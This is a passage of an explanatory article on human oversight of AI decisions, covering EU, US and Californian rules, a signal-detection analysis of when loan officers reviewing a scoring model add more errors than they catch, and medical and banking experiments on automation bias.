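Agencies must train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI and use its output, and review its performance periodically. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "commensurate with the risks", according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says*. An agency needs a plan to discontinue a system that performs poorly, and must stop using it if it cannot properly mitigate the risks. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days to document compliance, which puts the deadline in April 2026, and that they must publicly disclose any waivers. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if a system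 refused an applicant without proper oversight, the applicant could not sue under it.

California comes closer to defining a human in the loop. The CPPA, the state's privacy agency, explains in *FSOR Appendix B* that its rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A system does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must "review and analyze" the output and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

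A loan officer who looked only at the score and the cut-off would fail the second condition. One who also read the payslip and bank statements, and could approve the loan, would pass. (The example is for illustration. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the rule matters more to employers and landlords than to lenders.)

The National Law Review explains that the rules do not apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions. Under a second, narrower exception, a business may avoid some consumer rights duties if it sends appeals to a reviewer who understands the output and can change the decision, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*.

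An earlier draft of California's rules, quoted in a public comment to the CPPA, also covered scores that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. That approach would have resembled *SCHUFA*. Under the final test, a system can stay outside the rules even if the reviewer relies heavily on its score, provided the reviewer has analysed the other relevant information.

| Rule | What happens if a qualified person genuinely reviews every decision or text |
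|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The oversight duties for a high-risk system still apply |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is not solely automated, though an earlier score may be (*SCHUFA*) |
| AI Act, Article 50, on published text | No AI label, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| OMB M-25-21 | The duties still apply if the AI output is a principal basis for the decision |
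| California | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |

When human review exempts a company from legal duties, the company has as much reason to describe weak reviewers as capable as it has to hire capable ones. The EU has tried to prevent this when deciding which systems are high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under draft Commission guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

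### Start dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. For the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

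If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Our lender could therefore launch its scoring model in 2026, leave the design alone and avoid Article 14 indefinitely. This gives it a reason to keep an old model, though retraining the model on newer loans could bring it under Article 14 if that counts as a significant change.

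The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The change affects the officers who use the language model, because Article 26's stricter requirement for trained overseers covers only high-risk systems.

### How effective, and how to prove it

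Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that a reviewer must flag and no maximum caseload. Suppose officers at one lender catch 90 of every 100 wrong refusals and officers at another catch 20. Both lenders may have trained their staff, given them authority and installed a stop button. The second lender's oversight is worse, but nobody can tell from the text of the Act whether it is unlawful. M-25-21's "commensurate with the risks" and California's "review and analyze" leave the same gap.

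Baum and Laux doubt that a threshold would be easy to write, because there is no objective standard for "safe enough" and the effectiveness of oversight depends on the technology, the individual and the setting. Neither this reasoning nor NIST's case against universal limits is an argument against requiring a deployer to measure and report its own hit rate.

Compliance is even harder to prove. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires the overseer to be capable, but a regulator can observe only whether the company assigned someone and trained them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to offer only an organisational chart and assume it is enough. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to meet or enforce the requirement, or who exactly the overseer should be.

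That complaint is slightly too strong, because guidance is coming. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has devoted its *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14, and the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 14 and Article 26. But a guideline that adds more procedure would not solve Bauer's problem.

Override records may not solve this problem either. If officers change 1 per cent of the model's recommendations, the model may be very good or the officers may be paying little attention. Planting files with known errors among the real ones, like the 50 false letters in the NIST example, would distinguish the two, but none of these laws expressly requires such a test.

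Bauer suggests using contracts instead. A supplier could promise to pay a customer some multiple of the loss if the human fallback fails. A supplier without capable overseers could not afford to keep that promise for long. The promise only has value if the supplier has the money and a court will enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. The customer would also have to prove that the fallback failed.

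## How a reviewer catches wrong outputs, and when review adds errors

The laws set no minimum for effective oversight, but a deployer can still measure how well its own oversight works. A reviewer can err by passing a bad output or by rejecting a good one, and the balance between these errors determines whether the review helps. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can also introduce their own errors and biases.

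### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's job with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal against background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The model needs four quantities:

- The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them.
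- The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake.
- Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It equals z(h) − z(f).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 60 per cent becomes about 0.25 and 5 per cent becomes about −1.64. A reviewer who flags 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of correct ones therefore has a sensitivity of 0.25 minus −1.64, or about 1.9.

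The formula assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages. A reviewer who flags outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a sensitivity of zero, however many they flag.

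A reviewer's threshold for reporting an error is separate from their ability to tell right from wrong outputs. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measure the threshold with the criterion c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], which is positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before reporting a signal. For the reviewer above, it is about 0.7. Two loan officers can be equally good at telling right from wrong and still flag very different numbers of files, because one is more suspicious by habit or has more to fear from missing an error.

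Langer and colleagues extend the model to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. If one loan officer thinks it unfair to penalise gaps in employment and another does not, they will disagree about which refusals are errors, and the lender cannot calculate either officer's hit rate until it chooses a standard.

### A month of reviews at the lender

Suppose 2 per cent of the scoring model's 10,000 recommendations in a month are wrong, slightly fewer than in the earlier example. Officers review all 10,000. Their hit rate is 60 per cent, so they catch 120 of the 200 errors and miss 80. Their false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, so they also flag 490 of the 9,800 correct recommendations. If every flag reverses the recommendation, the month ends with 80 + 490 = 570 errors, nearly three times as many as the model made on its own.

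Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, four flags in five are mistaken. The officers could flag more or fewer files without getting better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. The table keeps their sensitivity at 1.9 and changes only the threshold.

| Officers' threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Errors after review |
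|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only glaring cases | 13.5% | 0.13% | 27 | 13 | 186 |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| Flag anything doubtful | 85.5% | 20% | 171 | 1,960 | 1,989 |

The first row shows the best result that officers with this sensitivity can achieve, and it reduces the total of 200 errors by only 14. A lender that judged its officers by errors caught would prefer the third row, where they catch the most errors but leave almost ten times as many as there were before review. With a sensitivity of 3 and the best threshold for it, the officers could bring the total down to about 109.

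### The break-even condition

Before review, the share of wrong outputs is e. After review, it consists of the errors the reviewer missed, e(1 − h), and the correct outputs the reviewer reversed, (1 − e)f. Review lowers the total when

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f < e,

which simplifies to

e·h > (1 − e)·f.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. At the lender, officers correct 1.2 per cent of all outputs and spoil 4.9 per cent. With the same hit rate, they would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.2 per cent to reduce errors overall. Their existing rates would be good enough if the model were wrong more than 7.7 per cent of the time.

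Review may therefore add more errors than it removes when an organisation buys a better model but keeps the same reviewers. If the model's error rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the reviewers' false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.12 per cent, or roughly one false alarm in every 800 correct files, for review to break even.

The condition counts all errors equally. If leaving a wrong output in place does k times as much harm as reversing a correct one, review is worthwhile when k·e·h > (1 − e)·f. For the lender, this means k must be more than about 4.1. A hospital whose AI system reads scans would probably accept four needless follow-up appointments to catch one missed tumour, so the same reviewer could be valuable there. The best threshold also changes, because it depends on both the frequency of errors and the payoffs, a standard result that *Theoretical, Measured and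 Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies.

In lending, the value of k depends on whose costs count. When an officer reverses a correct refusal, the lender makes a loan that is likely to go bad, which may cost it more than the profit it loses by turning away a good applicant. For the lender, k could therefore be below 1, but an applicant who was wrongly refused would put it much higher.

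The worked example also assumes that every flag changes the outcome. That would be too pessimistic for the refusal letters, because an officer who flags a correct letter will usually rewrite it into another correct letter, so the false alarm wastes only the officer's time. For loan decisions, the lender can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged files to a second officer. Of the month's 610 flagged files, 120 are wrong. If the second officer judges them independently with the same hit and false-alarm rates, they confirm 72 of the real errors and about 25 of the false alarms, leaving about 153 errors at the end of the month.

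That calculation holds only if the second officer does not simply agree with the first. If the second officer confirms nine in ten flags regardless of what the file contains, the total is 533. Even without such deference, independence is hard to arrange. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who work in similar conditions, and see errors equally rarely, can make the same mistakes. Reviewing flagged files a second time also cannot catch the 80 errors that nobody flagged.

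### Sending only the risky cases to review

The lender can instead use risk-based routing, which sends officers only the recommendations that a routing score rates most likely to be wrong. If the 1,000 riskiest cases contain 150 of the 200 errors, and the hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before, officers catch 90 errors, miss 60 and reverse about 43 correct recommendations. The 9,000 unreviewed cases contain the other 50 errors, so about 153 final decisions are wrong. This happens to match the result of the second look, but with 1,000 reviews instead of 10,610.

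The same officers do more good here because 15 per cent of the files they review are wrong, well above the break-even rate of 7.7 per cent. But this works only if the routing score selects files that are more likely to be wrong. If it were no better than a random draw, the 1,000 files would contain about 20 errors, officers would catch 12 and reverse 49 correct recommendations, and total errors would rise to 237. Review by these officers reduces errors only if at least 77 of the 1,000 routed files are wrong.

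The AI system's own confidence, the obvious score for routing outputs to a reviewer, can be a poor guide to which ones are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. Depending on the system, stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 56 to 71 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The more accurate systems did no better on this measure.

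GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to reach a target of 76 per cent correct after review, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of its cases to a person, while Claude Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the procedure for choosing a cut-off sent every case to review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would resolve 90 per cent of the cases sent to them, so the study tested the routing but not the reviewers' accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes another routing scheme and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Under that assumption, our lender's 153 errors would fall to 50.

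If the scoring model misjudges newly self-employed applicants because it learned from few of them, the lender's confidence score may be as high for them as for everyone else. The validator's finding is more useful for deciding which files to review. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 12 per cent of this group, which is above break-even, and 2 per cent of everyone else, which is well below it. Sending all newly self-employed applicants to an officer would therefore reduce errors, even if every one of them had a high confidence score.

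The cut-off should also vary with the kind of output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that a lender should review an output if the probability that it is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of reviewing and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs $5 and 3 per cent of reviewed outputs are still wrong. The lender should then review any output less than 96.5 per cent likely to be correct if an error costs $1,000, but only those less than 72 per cent likely to be correct if an error costs $20.

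Some of the remaining cases are still worth reviewing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags likely errors in US food-assistance payments for staff to correct. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if they also continued ordinary reviews. An EU lender would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the 9,000 decisions that no officer sees would be solely automated.

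### What moves the two rates

The most direct way to raise sensitivity is to give the reviewer information that the model did not have, such as the payslip for the wrongly entered salary. Gaube and colleagues add that the reviewer must also notice the information and interpret it correctly. A payslip on page 14 of a scanned file, for example, doesn't help if the reviewer misses it.

Often no such document exists, and the reviewer has no independent way to check the output. For these cases, *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) suggests "defeaters", meaning information that the system is unreliable in a specific case. An example would be a notice on newly self-employed applicants' files that the model is unreliable for them. A general warning that the model makes mistakes would appear on files whether the output was right or wrong, so it could make officers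 more suspicious without helping them tell which outputs are wrong.

More review time also catches more errors, though each extra minute helps less than the last. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). If the three minutes our officers have per file are enough to find 60 per cent of errors, six minutes would find 84 per cent and twelve minutes 97 per cent. The formula covers only errors that the file can reveal, and it leaves out false alarms, which might rise if officers with spare time start to find fault with good files.

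The more people trust a system, the less time they choose to spend checking its outputs. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes saves about 12 minutes per task, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the errors that slipped through. Even a reviewer who knows the true error rate will sensibly check less as the AI improves. In the model, this reduced checking cancels out the AI's lower error rate. The work gets faster, but the share of finished work that contains an error stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

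The order in which the officer sees the file and the model's verdict also matters. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and will tend to miss the same errors. He proposes comparing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses with the share missed of errors planted by someone else. If officers missed 40 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the scoring model's own, the ratio would be 1.5. Of 200 model errors a month, they would miss 120, rather than the 80 the lender expected from the planted files.

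The remedy is to have officers record their own decision before they see the score, and to look more closely whenever the two disagree. Ghanem treats the benefit as a hypothesis still to be tested directly. Benk and Miller's experiment gives it some support, because people who saw an AI recommendation accepted an answer on less evidence, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Baum and Laux note that the value of a human check often depends on whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system or through it. But deciding every file from scratch takes longer than checking a recommendation, so the lender could do this more easily for 1,000 routed cases than for 10,000.

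A ranking of the inputs that lowered the score shows the officer what to check, so it should raise sensitivity. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile" gives the officer nothing to check, and may make a wrong refusal sound as reasonable as a correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, describes two possible effects of longer explanations. They could make errors harder to detect, or they could raise suspicion by giving the overseer more steps to doubt. Measuring sensitivity and threshold can separate these effects, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

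Reviewers can be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in visual search studies can climb from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets become rare. People mostly keep their ability to recognise a target but demand more evidence before reporting one. Checking a loan file differs from searching an X-ray image, but reviewers could still catch a smaller share of errors in a real queue, where one file in 50 is wrong, than in a training course where half are. A lender should therefore be wary of relying on a hit rate from training.

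One response is to plant test cases. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted targets helped people find more of the real ones without raising more false alarms, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. The lender would therefore need to plant misread incomes, outdated credit records and other errors its model actually makes, and update the set as the model changes. But in a breast-screening study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

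Finally, officers need to be able to overrule the model without penalty. If approving a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it takes a form, a manager's signature and ten minutes that count against a daily target, officers will override only when they are very sure. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a design principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career under such targets. The lender still needs reasons for overrides, as the allegations against Earnest show. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always easier.

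### What a deployer would need to measure

The lender's ordinary records show what officers changed but not whether the officers were right, so the lender cannot use them to tell whether review is helping. It needs to know the correct answers for at least some files. The table sets out one way to get them.

| Quantity | How the lender could measure it |
|---|---|
| Error rate before review | Someone who cannot see the score or the officer's decision decides a random sample of applications afresh |
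| Hit rate | Plant files with known errors, of the kinds the model really makes, and count how many officers flag |
| False-alarm rate | Plant correct files, including some that look odd, and count how many officers flag |
| Errors after review | Decide afresh one sample of files that officers changed and another of files they left alone |
| Independence from the model | Compare misses on planted errors with misses on the model's own; check how often officers recorded a view before seeing the score |
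| Working conditions | Record the time per file, the length of the queue and how much longer an override takes than an acceptance |

The odd-looking correct files matter because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) observes, a test that scores only hits would give full marks to an officer who flagged everything. Small tests can also produce perfect scores by luck, and z is infinite for a perfect score. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and divide by one more than the number of errors in the files, so an officer who catches 20 out of 20 gets a hit rate of 97.6 per cent.

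Testing officers with planted errors takes many files. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 74 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their false-alarm rate is below the 1.2 per cent needed to break even, they would have to handle about 240 correct files without any false alarms. Sampling real files instead is a slow way to find misses, because the 9,390 files that officers leave alone contain only 80 errors, or about four in a sample of 500.

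Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which each AI system would reach its target. With the routing rules they chose, that rate was 67.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. A deployer could write a minimum rate like this into its oversight policy and test its staff against it.

An override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it cannot replace these measurements. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking it alongside the reasons for overrides, review times and training, but adds that a high rate may not mean good oversight and that someone should also review individual cases. Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, which at least identifies reviewers who never override a system known to make mistakes.

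Suppose 200 of the lender's 10,000 recommendations are wrong and officers override 100 recommendations that month. If all 100 were errors, 100 errors remain. If the officers picked files at random, they corrected about two errors and created about 98, which leaves about 296. The override rate is 1 per cent in both cases. In the worked example it was 6.1 per cent, which could be mistaken for careful review in a compliance report, even though the officers nearly tripled the number of errors.

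## What experiments show about human reviewers

When researchers know the right answers, they can test whether reviewers remove more errors than they add. Most of the experiments come from medicine, where surgery, a biopsy or a panel of specialists can establish the right answer. A complete experiment would measure the accuracy of the AI alone, people alone, and the two together. Many studies leave out one of these measurements, which limits what they can show.

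### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Bauer supports his doubts about Article 14 with a study of knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined MRI scans of 200 knees to decide whether a ligament was torn. Each clinician did this twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. Beforehand, the researchers explained how accurate the system was, showed examples of its mistakes and warned the clinicians not to rely on it completely.

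The 45.5 per cent refers to 132 of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with AI in 8,000 diagnoses. In those 132 cases, the AI was wrong and the clinician agreed with it, although the same clinician got the same scan right without help. In 833 other cases, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician to the right answer where they had been wrong without it. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with AI, and the least specialised doctors gained most.

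| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Seconds per scan without AI | Seconds per scan with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 16.1 | 8.9 |

The published counts also show that the clinicians were more accurate than the AI they reviewed, at 96.4 per cent compared with 90.9 per cent. They reached the right answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases where it was right, which easily passes the break-even test for review. One likely reason is that the clinicians could read each patient's history and physical examination, while the AI worked from the scan.

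Automation bias was still substantial. When the AI was wrong about a scan that clinicians could diagnose unaided, they followed it about one time in four, though some of these cases may be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same answer to the same scan twice. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. The clinicians had received the kind of warning that might satisfy Article 14's awareness requirement, but they still could not tell when they were following bad advice.

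Reviewers do much worse when researchers plant mistakes in the AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

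Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

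Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had AI advice and had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the course helped.

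*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six cases, and three of the model's recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

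The traffic light probably helped because it was a defeater, a warning about a specific case. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the trial cannot show whether the three models would have detected the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

Another option is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it when its score fell within a certain range. The researchers estimated from the two existing rounds that withholding the AI's diagnosis in such cases would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but they did not test this on clinicians. In simulations, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) found that withholding predictions helps when the person is more accurate than the AI, but that showing them all is better when the AI is more accurate. A deployer therefore has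 to know which is more accurate before deciding what to hide.

### Bank staff and a discriminatory model

Oversight is also supposed to protect people from discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether it does for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

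In the first of three groups, 460 professionals decided alone. The second group, of 474, saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The third, of 477, saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without either model, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model left nationality bias in place.

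The professionals often ignored both models, so automation bias does not explain this result. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The professionals overrode the model partly to suit their own preferences, so their override rate alone would have given a false impression of vigilance. The little influence the model had was still enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

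In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override a model and whether their past decisions had been right. Our lender could tell its loan officers both. A loan officer who hears that the model underrates the newly self-employed, and later learns which overrides were correct, has a better chance of correcting the model's mistakes than one told only to watch for bias.

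The experiment has limits. The average payment was about €4 to €6, the loans were part of a game, and nobody could sue. Real loan officers might take more care, but they would also have less time and more files.

### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either model every time. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that this is common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that, across more than a hundred studies, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was more accurate, but the combination did better than either alone when it was not.

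A human-AI combination can perform worse than the AI alone and still perform better than the person alone. The meta-analysis is therefore no reason for a hospital to take AI away from its doctors, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that a doctor will make a good AI system safer.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let some of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors thus gained almost nothing from access to the model, even though it scored 16 points higher on its own than the doctors without it.

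The combination may have beaten the AI in the knee study but not here because the knee clinicians had information the AI lacked. They also saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis. Here, the doctor and GPT-4 worked from the same written case, so the doctor had no additional information with which to correct the model. Two studies that differ in many other ways can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the example of the loan officer, who improves on the model by using information from a payslip that the model doesn't have.

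Tests that use written cases probably overstate the AI's performance, because someone has already collected the relevant facts and put them in order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) instead tested AI suggestions that appeared while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It argues that the value of such a system may depend on how its suggestions enter the doctor's reasoning, as well as on the model's quality.

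Today's models are considerably better than GPT-4, and a better model makes it harder for reviewers to correct at least as many errors as they introduce. The 2024 results therefore shouldn't reassure a deployer that has since upgraded its model.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other.

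In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to call back for more tests any woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues decided together.

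*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | AI decides the number of readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
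| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. The rate of interval cancers was lower, but this could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. That range excludes a rise of more than 20 per cent, which is what the trial was designed to show.

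MASAI had several features that the less successful arrangements lacked. Radiologists searched each scan before seeing the AI's marks, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's answer before forming a view. The radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start, however, so they were not fully independent of the AI. The riskiest scans got a second reader. The readers were specialists, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. The bank staff, by contrast, had no feedback on whether their choices were right.

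The trial cannot show which of these features mattered, because it tested them as a package. The AI may also have been better than the advice in the staged experiments, where researchers made between 30 and 50 per cent of the suggestions wrong. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the results don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected. MASAI shows that one combination of people and AI did better than two people, but not whether the people were an effective check on the AI. The trial also took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

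Our lender could copy much of the design. It could assign one officer to ordinary files and two to risky ones. It could also wait until an officer had recorded a first opinion before showing the inputs that lowered the score. The follow-up would be harder to copy because the Swedish researchers could look for missed cancers in the cancer registry, while no registry records which refused applicants would have repaid.

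### Loss of skill

A lender that switches off its scoring model needs loan officers who can still decide on applications without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who routinely use AI perform worse without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

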